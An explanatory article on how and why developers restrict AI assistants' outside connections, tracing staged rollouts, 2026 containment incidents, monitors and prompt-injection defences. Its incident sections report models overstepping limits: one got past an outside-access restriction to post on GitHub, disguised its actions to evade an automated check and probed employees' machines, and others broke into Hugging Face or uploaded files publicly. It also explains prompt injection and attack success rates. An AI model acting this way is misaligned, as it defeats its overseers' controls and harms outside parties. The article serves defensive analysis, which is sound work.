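# Why developers limit an AI assistant's access to outside information and other AI models

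## What does it mean for an AI system to consult an outside intelligence?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and executes sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Many of these actions depend on something outside the model, such as a web page, a mailbox or a second model. Developers decide which of these sources the assistant can access. They often train, test and first release a system with access to only a few, then add more later.

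Suppose a user asks whether the manufacturer has recalled her blood-pressure medicine this week. An assistant with no outside connections has only its weights (the numbers set during training, which store what the model learned), its instructions, and whatever the user typed or attached. None of these includes a recall announced on Tuesday, so the assistant should say it cannot know and point her to the regulator's recall list rather than guess confidently. If she pastes in the regulator's notice, the assistant can compare the batch numbers with the one on her box.

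An assistant with a search tool sends a short query, receives titles and passages, and answers from those. Another assistant might instead ask a different company's model and get a paragraph back. That paragraph may draw on a search run that morning or only on what that model learned in training some time ago, and the assistant may have no way to tell which.

The most elaborate version splits the job among several agents, which are models that use tools over several steps with some independence. One agent checks the regulator's list, another searches the user's email for the pharmacy receipt and its batch number, and another drafts a message to the pharmacist. Each can connect to other systems, so the user may have little idea where the details of her prescription have gone.

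An outside source is anything a system can consult during a task other than its weights, its instructions and the user's material. A connection is any channel through which the system can send or receive information while it works.

### Five kinds of outside source

It helps to sort outside sources by where the outgoing message lands. For the recall question, the exchanges look like this:

| Source | What goes out | What comes back |
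|---|---|---|
| Stored web pages | A query to an index of saved pages | Passages as they stood on the day of copying |
| The live internet | A request to the regulator's own server, or a completed form | The page as it is now, or a notice that the form arrived |
| The user's connected accounts | A search of her mailbox, or a new email in her name | Private material: the receipt, the batch number, the doctor's name |
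| Outside models | The question, with as much of her situation as the assistant includes | Prose composed for this one request, with or without sources |
| People | A message to the pharmacist | A reply some hours later, or something the pharmacist does because of the message |

An AI system that reads from an outside source can take in material that is false, outdated or hostile. When it sends something out, the risk is that it discloses private information or changes something in the world, and neither can be reliably undone. Most connections allow both reading and sending, but the balance between them varies widely.

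Searching stored pages comes closest to reading without acting on anything. An offline web copy is a collection of saved and indexed pages that a model can search without touching live sites. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built one in 2026 for training its most capable models. The company's reason, quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, was that the models can interact with the content "without risk of affecting external systems". They can still learn to browse, search and use applications there, according to the company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The drawback is that saved pages go out of date. A copy made in September cannot include a medicine recall issued in October, and an old page that lists the medicine as safe could mislead the user more than no page at all.

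The live internet is the public network as it is now, where a request can affect other people's systems. Even a page view lets the site's owner see that somebody requested the page, and submitting a form can have a greater effect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its own tests in 2026 and found several unwanted form submissions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* recounts that an unreleased model submitted a real government form after it lost the practice copy. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

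The police department's filters flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the department's crime centre. Anthropic considers the cases it has found to have had minimal real-world effect, but the department objected that nobody told the city for two months. A handful of cases from one company's review can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a rule written for reading information can easily miss an ordinary way of sending it.

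The tip also belongs in the category of people, since a person often reads what is submitted through a web form. People differ from the other sources because consulting them takes up their time and they may act on what they receive. The risk can be much worse than spam. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to give them the tools a real attacker has. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in that evaluation went beyond their task by taking sustained action against real people.

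When an assistant is connected to a user's accounts, even reading is sensitive. The assistant usually reaches these accounts through a connector, a packaged link to another service such as a mailbox or a document store. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists what a workplace agent can draw on: attached files, memory if someone has switched it on, connected apps, and the surrounding conversation when the agent runs inside the chat service Slack. What the agent can reach in practice depends on the permissions in the original system, the scope each app has, the connectors and actions an administrator has enabled, and how the agent signs in. The same agent can therefore see more for one employee than for another. Incoming email adds the risk of prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in outside material as if they came from its user.

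An outside model is an AI model, or another running copy of the same model, that is not an authorised part of the task. Authorisation matters more than who made the model. The helper agents in the recall example are inside the task because its designer put them there. An identical copy working on a stranger's request is outside it, and so is another company's model until someone with authority over the task approves it. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI applies a similar rule in training, allowing agents to communicate only with approved agents. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in September 2026 a system in training reached another company's chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access.

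### How a tool call works

A language model can only produce text. When an assistant appears to open a web page or send an email, other software is doing it for the model. Engineers call this exchange between the model and the software a tool call.

At the start of a task, the software gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs. The model can request a tool in its ordinary output, using an agreed format. For the recall question, it might name the search tool and supply the medicine's name with the words "recall" and "October 2026". The software recognises the format, pauses the model and examines the request. It can carry the request out, refuse it, or ask the user first. It then adds the result to the model's input as text, and the model continues from there and may make another request. A regulator's notice, an error message and a stranger's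 hostile instruction all reach the model as text in this way.

The user doesn't have to ask for any of this. AI Engineer, in its notes on a talk at its 2025 conference, gives an example from the release of OpenAI's o3 model. When asked about a picture, the model can write and run code that crops the image or extracts its text, although nobody told it to run code. Developers therefore cannot count on users to notice when the model uses a connection.

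A request passes from the model to software to the network, and developers can restrict it at any of those points. They can train the model not to write certain requests and to stop when a tool refuses. An instruction such as "do not submit the form" also depends on training, since it works only as well as the model has learned to follow it. In one of the Anthropic tests that Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. It seems to have misread the website, and good intentions would not have prevented that.

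A check in the surrounding software does not depend on the model's judgement. Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* starts from the rule that an agent never approves its own action. Instead, a separate layer of fixed rules allows or denies each action the agent proposes. The permissions on the user's account still apply, and the layer narrows them for the agent. For the recall assistant, the layer could allow searches and page views and deny every form submission.

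However, it is hard to write fixed rules that account for an action's purpose. In guidance for businesses on agent security, OpenAI describes an agent that handles invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but access to a payment service doesn't give the agent authority to renew the subscription, because a renewal is a contract and nobody gave the agent the task of signing contracts.

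The last place to limit access is the computer and network on which the model's actions run. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer in which software carries out those actions, so that mistakes stay inside it. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, and the system refuses all others. When Willison (2026) experimented with ChatGPT's sandbox in January 2026, it had something close to an allowlist. Code that the model wrote could not make general requests to the internet, but the standard tools for installing software packages could fetch them through selected internal channels. A separate tool could download from certain public addresses. The product's level of internet access therefore depended on which part of it made the request.

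A network block works regardless of what the model writes, provided the block is sound. But it is coarse, because an allowlist that includes a regulator's website gives access to both the recall page and the complaint form. A system with "no internet" may also still have some channels to the outside. Business Standard reports that after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI reduced the routes out of its research systems but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication.

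Developers combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists alignment (making a model behave as intended), security measures that limit what the model can reach or affect, and monitoring. A monitor is an automated system that reads a model's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and raises alerts. It does not close a connection itself, but staff can stop the work in response to an alert.

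### From training to general release

A model can have very different connections at different stages of development and use. During training, developers adjust its weights, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. During evaluation, testers measure what it can do and how it behaves. The developer's staff then use the model internally, and selected outsiders often get a limited preview before general release. Early deployment is the period from first internal use to general release. The order is not strict, because evaluation runs alongside training and continues after release.

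Limits on a model's access can change from one stage to the next. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without the live internet. Once a model is in internal use, however, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and gives more weight to alignment and system-level controls as the model's access widens. A safety review precedes each advance.

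OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explicitly distinguishes its research settings from those in which customers use released models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 are narrower still. They cover reinforcement learning and leave out both internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. A ChatGPT user therefore can't infer from a headline about OpenAI cutting off the internet whether her assistant can look up a recall.

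A model's outside connections can shrink as well as grow from one stage to the next. The AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation required internet access that a cautious product might never offer. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic later restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. Safeguards can vary too. Until August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

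Internal use is the hardest stage for outsiders to observe. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. The paper warns that an internally deployed system may have different permissions and safeguards from the public version, and acknowledges a large gap in public information about the practice. OpenAI has since published more, but outsiders still depend mostly on the developer's own description.

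### What a system can reach and who can use it

Limiting "access" can mean restricting what a system can reach or who may use it. OpenAI did the first when it removed the live internet from training, and the second when it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, a decision it attributes to needing more time to meet its safety standards. Stix and colleagues propose limiting who may use a system inside companies as well, with tiers of access that depend on an employee's need for the system and perhaps on security clearance.

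A developer can limit who uses an assistant without limiting what the assistant can reach, and vice versa. Millions of people could use an assistant that has no outside connections, while a dozen engineers work with an unreleased model that can browse the web and edit the company's code. Limiting users mainly guards against people who would misuse a capable system, and limiting reach guards against what the system itself might do or take in, even when the user is trustworthy.

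An assistant's access to outside sources and users' access to a model overlap when the user is itself an AI system. Stix and colleagues count AI systems, alongside employees, among those that may have privileged access to an internal model. In the recall example, the other company's model is an outside source for the assistant, and the assistant is a customer of that model. The assistant's developer could block the exchange by closing the connection, and the other company could do so by refusing to serve the assistant.

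## How have developers opened connections in stages?

In 2021 OpenAI trained a model with live access to the web. In 2026 it stopped doing this with its most capable models. In between, OpenAI and Anthropic released several products that began with few connections and gained more, in one case after eighteen days. Their grounds for adding connections varied widely. Anthropic published attack tests for one product, OpenAI relied on a period of supervised use for an internal model, and both companies have added connections largely because customers wanted them.

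### WebGPT and the burden of proof

The 2021 model was WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Nakano and colleagues trained to answer long questions by looking things up. It used a text-only browser with a short list of commands that let it search Bing, follow links, scroll, find a phrase on a page, and save quotations to support its answers. It had access to the live web both during training and afterwards, so it could give up-to-date answers.

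In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano and colleagues consider what might have happened if the browser had also handled forms. The model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, even if no human had shown it how. If it had discovered this trick during reinforcement learning, the reward for a well-supported answer would have made the model more likely to use it again.

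Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low because its browser allowed only a narrow set of actions, which did not include filling in forms, and the model seemed far too weak to find a way around the limits. The second reason would weaken as models became more capable, so they concluded that developers should then face a higher burden of proof for web access, even when the access is only for training. They suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access early, but they did not say how much proof would be enough.

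### ChatGPT gains browsing, loses it and gets it back

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without web browsing, so it had little information about events after 2021. The company presented the release as a research preview to gather feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses, and did not present the lack of web access as a safety measure.

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, and offered them first to a small group from a waiting list. It cited demand from users, who had been asking for plugins from the start. It also described dangers found in red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to make a safeguard fail. Without safeguards, plugins could expose ChatGPT to prompt injection or send fraudulent emails.

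One of OpenAI's own plugins was a web browser. It kept WebGPT's main restriction, so it could retrieve pages but not submit forms. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction reduced the risks but did not remove them. In May 2023, the company began offering browsing and other plugins to all paying subscribers.

On 3 July OpenAI withdrew browsing because ChatGPT sometimes supplied the full text of a web page when a user asked for it, and OpenAI wanted to fix this out of consideration for content owners. When browsing returned on 27 September, it followed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should not visit. It also identified itself to websites so that owners could control its visits.

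The fix therefore addressed the concern that had led OpenAI to close the connection, but a restored feature may be safer only in the respect that led to its withdrawal. In this case, the fix gave publishers more control but did not protect users whose assistant opened a page with hidden instructions.

### Later products open more quickly

Claude had no web search for its first two years as a public product. Anthropic added the feature in March 2025 for paying users in the United States, and extended it to all plans worldwide that May. It explained the change mostly by its usefulness, saying that financial analysts could get current market data, shoppers could compare products, and Claude would cite its sources. ChatGPT had offered browsing for well over a year by then, so Anthropic also had a competitive reason to add it.

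OpenAI opened internet access for its coding agent, Codex, much faster. When OpenAI released Codex as a research preview on 16 May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked on a task. It could use only the code the user had supplied and any software installed beforehand. OpenAI described this isolation as a security measure. But programmers often need to install a package or run a test that contacts an outside service, and on 3 June OpenAI let them turn on internet access.

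The connection stayed off by default, and OpenAI warned users about prompt injection and leaked code. OpenAI had little time in eighteen days to learn about rare failures, so the change makes more sense as a way to let users decide. Users know which project the agent is working on and how much a leak would matter, but they may know much less about how often attacks succeed.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers on Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. The agent could click and type in the user's own browser, which might be signed in to their bank or email. Anthropic blocked some categories of website, including financial services, and had Claude ask the user before taking high-risk actions.

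Anthropic limited the pilot because of prompt injection, and reported that its safeguards had cut the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. It wanted to bring the rate much closer to zero before a wider release. This goal had no specific threshold, but it at least gave outsiders a measure to ask about. Anthropic then opened the agent to all Max subscribers in November and to its other paid plans in December.

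### A long-running model at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI opened, closed and reopened access to an unreleased model. It had built the model to work on hard problems for very long periods without supervision, and the model had already disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when staff began limited, monitored use of the model.

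OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed some of the model's most worrying behaviour. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

One failure came while the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the competition's instructions, which were to submit work publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent about an hour getting past the restriction on outside access, where earlier models had given up.

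OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which built on the discovery while the company Prime Intellect was evaluating the model on the same competition.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. An automated check blocked its first attempt. The model then disguised its actions so that the check would not recognise them, and it stated this purpose both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. A safeguard that examines one action at a time can miss such behaviour, because each step may look acceptable by itself.

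OpenAI paused the internal deployment and used the failures to write new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them. A new monitor checks the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a limit. It can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

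To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention since then.

Few developers have explained a reopening in this much detail, but the evidence still has gaps. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it replayed or what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught. It notes that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so a replay without unwanted actions may partly reflect chance. The replayed tasks also came from known incidents, so they are better evidence about old failures than about new ones.

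"Low severity" is OpenAI's own judgement too, and some readers might disagree with it. The label covers a session in which the model, for no good reason, explored other running machines that belonged to its user and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

The weeks of monitored use could reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, but a few weeks without a serious incident cannot rule out rare failures. If staff ran 1,000 independent sessions and saw no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 by the usual 95% standard. OpenAI does not say how many sessions staff ran, and any such estimate also assumes that the monitor notices every serious incident. The company has kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often, so the system that staff use now may differ from the one that OpenAI replayed.

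Testing a model with a small group of users first does little to protect outsiders if the model can still reach them. Companies routinely try unreleased products on their own employees, and the public is usually safe if something goes wrong. But in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared a misbehaving internal model to a new airplane that falls on bystanders during a test flight.

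Adler was responding to two disclosures by OpenAI. The company published its account of the long-running model, and the next day it announced that models in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face.

### Developers close connections in 2026

In response to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to its August account, OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work one job at a time. Some jobs resumed under the new controls and others needed changes first.

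This opening was also staged, but it went task by task and involved no customers. OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model it was then preparing, it required monitoring for any tool use. By 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research.

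OpenAI estimates that monitoring under the new arrangements takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also reports that the arrangements were very expensive and delayed its frontier research.

Developers next restricted live access during training. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. In several, models sent material out without permission. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* describes a model that uploaded a photograph from its task to use an outside image-search service. In another incident, agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open one another's files because OpenAI had set up the file system badly. They put the spreadsheet on a public service so that other agents could download it.

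These agents were trying to finish their assigned work, and a better file system might have removed the reason for the upload. OpenAI repaired the file system and, according to Mediafax, later switched off live internet access during training. OpenAI cautioned against using the six incidents, which it described as individual cases, to estimate how often its models behave this way.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 23 October. According to the company's statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI had already removed live access and built its offline web copy when a model in training found a way out on 20 September. The company paused frontier training to strengthen its containment and resumed on 1 October. Headlines presented the explanation as a new policy, and ETV Bharat treats 1 October as the start of internet-free training, but the restriction was in place before the September incident.

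OpenAI had teams of agents search its research environments for weaknesses. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of isolated machines, and hidden ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences.

OpenAI has also made this kind of red-teaming part of its safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI uses them to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead securely.

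OpenAI accepts that live access is useful for teaching a model to browse. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the company does without it because a capable, misaligned agent could use the connection to affect systems outside OpenAI's control. Nakano and colleagues could rely partly on WebGPT's limited capabilities, but OpenAI now plans for a model that is able and willing to look for ways around its restrictions. The company requires its limits to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach" them.

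### Anthropic's narrower decision

Anthropic had announced a similar restriction two weeks earlier, on 9 October. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, describes it as a limit on the company's newest models. Search Engine Journal reports more specifically that Anthropic extended the restriction on live internet access from some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations to all its internal evaluations. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products.

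Both accidental and deliberate internet connections had caused trouble for Anthropic over the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew. In the AI Security Institute's test, the testers had deliberately provided internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 still took actions that nobody had authorised.

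A company can have good reason to keep the web open to customers while closing it to its own testers. In the summer's cyber tests, Anthropic and the institute ran Claude without its usual cyber safeguards to learn what the model could do. Search Engine Journal reports that many of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October also began with unclear or impossible tasks. A customer can give an impossible task too, but she may be there to notice the problem and change the request, whereas a test can run many times with nobody watching.

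Developers often compare models on public tests of web search, which run on the live internet by default. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. It also began to fix or remove training environments that encouraged Claude to work around restrictions. For training, Anthropic announced changes to what its environments reward, while OpenAI removed the live connection for all its frontier models.

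Anthropic tested its new detection and blocking measures on the cases it had reported, and they stopped every one. It still kept the wider restriction in place until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. OpenAI had restored access to its long-running model, for limited internal use, after a less complete result on replayed incidents. Anthropic was more cautious about assuming that measures that work on known cases will also work on unknown ones.

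### Why the change took time

Commenters on social media had been urging OpenAI to disconnect its models for months before October. An anonymous security engineer at the company wrote in September that almost every one of his posts drew five to ten such comments, according to InfoCom. He thought they showed how little the public knew about conditions inside a laboratory. Training requires many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, modify and test the training environments. Each change can create a connection that someone has to secure.

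Adler had raised a more practical objection in *Fortune*. A company that cut its data centres off from the internet entirely would have to move its research teams into the buildings, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone.

OpenAI's policy closes the path from the model to the live web, but researchers can still work from their offices and the company still runs some network services. This is less expensive than cutting a building off from all outside networks, but it leaves more to secure. The engineer's point about complexity therefore still applies.

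### Grounds for reopening a connection

Commercial demand was one reason developers opened most of these connections in their products, and it is a legitimate one. An assistant that can't look up today's medicine recalls, for example, may fail someone who needs that information. But developers still need other evidence that a connection is safe, because demand can only show that it would be useful.

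A measured attack rate is easier for outsiders to assess. If Anthropic reports a fall from 23.6% to 11.2%, a reader can see that about one test attack in nine still succeeded, and can ask for the next figure. But the rate covers only attempts to take control of the assistant. OpenAI's long-running model posted its results in public without being attacked, so even complete resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented that failure.

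Monitored use can expose failures of this second kind, and OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate them all. Because the model acts in real conditions, some failures will happen before anyone has a safeguard for them. Monitored use is easiest to defend when staff can undo the model's actions, and much harder when the model can publish information or affect people who never agreed to the trial.

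Fixed tests and monitored use can also produce different results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", which roughly means that a model reasons about the test it is taking. Models that did this often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows somebody is checking. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in practice. A developer could therefore use the scores to decide which of two models should get a connection first, but could not treat them as the rate of misbehaviour to expect afterwards.

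Developers can use a safety case to bring all this evidence together and state the conditions under which it applies. The safety cases that OpenAI described in October help it decide whether training and evaluation can proceed securely. Even with a convincing argument that a model will stay inside a closed environment, OpenAI would need further evidence that the same model would behave well on the live web.

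OpenAI intends to keep live access closed until better safeguards justify more access, but Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, points out that the company did not specify which improvements would be enough. Anthropic's condition is a little more concrete because it names the behaviour that its safeguards must catch. However, it doesn't specify how often they would have to succeed, or on which tests, before Anthropic would call them reliable.

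A developer has some reason not to tie restored access to a fixed number. If a laboratory promised to restore access once its monitor caught 99% of known violations, its engineers could meet the target by tuning the monitor to those violations, and the monitor could still miss new kinds of failure. The developer could instead commit in advance to the kinds of evidence it will require and to an outside review of that evidence. Without such a commitment, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it reopened a connection because the safeguards improved or because the restriction had become too expensive.

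## How can outside information harm an assistant's users?

Someone who controls a web page, an email or a shared document can use prompt injection, which means putting instructions in the text that direct another person's assistant. The user may have asked only for a summary, and may never see the text that changed what the assistant did. Anthropic kept the first release of its browser agent small because of this risk, and OpenAI warned of the same attack when it let Codex users turn on internet access. False information can also harm users, even when it contains no hidden instructions.

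### How prompt injection works

When a user asks about a recall of her blood-pressure medicine, the assistant may open a web page to answer. The model's input then contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and the page's text in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The model generates its response from the whole sequence.

Suppose the page's author has hidden a sentence in it that tells any AI system to do something else. The model was trained to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is much of what makes it useful, but it cannot reliably tell that this instruction came from a stranger. If it obeys, the software receives a tool call that looks like any other.

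Prompt injection doesn't work every time. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models respond differently from one attempt to the next, so a developer can make an attack less likely to succeed by warning the model about hostile text. But attackers can word an instruction in endless ways, and nobody can be confident that the warning will always work. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website's form ends up as a command to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, so even a label that marks a passage as untrusted is more text that the model has to learn to follow.

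Willison also distinguishes prompt injection, which makes a model act against its user's interests, from jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its own rules. Developers who confuse the two may ignore prompt injection because they think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer.

A model that ignored every instruction in outside material would be safer but much less useful. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent summarising a problem report in a software project. The report depends on a second one, so the agent reads both and gives a more complete answer. Tool documentation also changes what an agent does, because the agent learns from it how to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a helpful adjustment from an attack by where the instruction came from and how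 far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble telling where an instruction came from.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal a user's data when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The attacker needs the untrusted content to get instructions to the model, the private data to have something worth stealing, and the outside connection to send the data out. Limiting an agent's connections can therefore protect the user even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

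Ways to send data out are easy to overlook. Email is obvious, but loading an image or showing the user a link can also send data out, because a web address can carry information. By June 2025 Willison had collected dozens of examples of such attacks on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. The attacker then received nothing, though the model might still be just as easy to mislead. Users who combine tools from several suppliers lose this protection, because no single vendor controls the combination.

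Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the argument into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

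Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it includes the words "change state". His three conditions describe data theft, while Meta's rule also covers attacks that make the agent delete files or make a payment without leaking data. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it might first read the web without access to private systems, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains that access. The switch has to last for the rest of the session because the untrusted text is still in the model's input.

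Willison, posting on Hacker News as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that one of the permitted pairs isn't safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police with no attacker involved, but the case shows how little private access an agent needs to cause trouble for a stranger. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and leaves spam, excessive privileges and the agent's own mistakes to other safeguards.

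### Mail, search and code

A mail assistant normally meets all three conditions because anyone can write to the user, her mailbox is private, and the assistant can send messages. Meta considers removing each condition in turn. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft. It could also work without access to real private data, but then it couldn't help her with her own mail.

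For someone who wants to ask her pharmacist about a recall, checking the draft is probably the best of these. The assistant can still read everything and write the message, and she presses send. Relying on trusted senders offers limited protection, because an attacker who takes over a friend's account can write from a trusted address. Checking drafts can fail too, because, as Meta acknowledges, people sometimes approve a warning without reading it.

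A public-search assistant reads untrusted pages and sends out requests, but if it has no connected accounts, an attacker has much less to steal. It passes both Willison's test and Meta's because it meets only two of the three conditions. A user's question may still reveal her medicine and dose, and a hijacked assistant could include these in a web request. Meta recommends telling users how the agent might share their data and running the browser without saved logins. If the developer later adds a mailbox connector, the assistant meets all three conditions even though its search tool has not changed. A developer therefore has to reconsider the whole combination of features whenever it adds one.

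The two tests can give different results for a coding agent. It reads private code, which may contain passwords, as well as packages, documentation and bug reports written by strangers. Willison describes a GitHub connector that met all three conditions on its own. It could read public reports that anyone can file, access private projects, and propose changes that exposed the private material.

Cutting off the network, as OpenAI did in the first release of Codex, stops this kind of theft. But the agent could still follow a malicious instruction in a package and damage the user's code. If the agent can change a system that matters, it has all three properties in Meta's rule, so somebody should review its work before the changes take effect.

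The coding agent in Meta's own example gives up untrusted input instead. This hypothetical agent works inside a company and can access and change some production systems. Software filters everything the agent reads by author, and people review material that the filter has blocked by mistake. This might suit a large company with plenty of its own code, but it would severely restrict an independent programmer who relies on other people's packages.

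### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacks adapted to the defence, and whether the rate is the percentage of attempts that succeeded or of targets on which at least one attempt succeeded.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 11.2% for its browser agent with safeguards. When it widened the release that November, it published results against an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines techniques already known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. With the original launch safeguards, its success rate was 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.6% against the newer Claude Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards reduced these rates to 2.0% and 1.4%.

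Those percentages are success rates for individual attacks. A real attacker may need only one success in 100 attempts, so the share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be much higher than 1.4%. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk.

In another test of Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded far more often when attackers had more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^100, or about 99%. The measured rate is lower, probably because the model resists almost every attack in some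 test cases and gives way early in others. A developer could report either 4.7% or 63% for the same model, depending on the number of attempts counted.

The success rate of attacks also varies with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, all 200 attempted attacks in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

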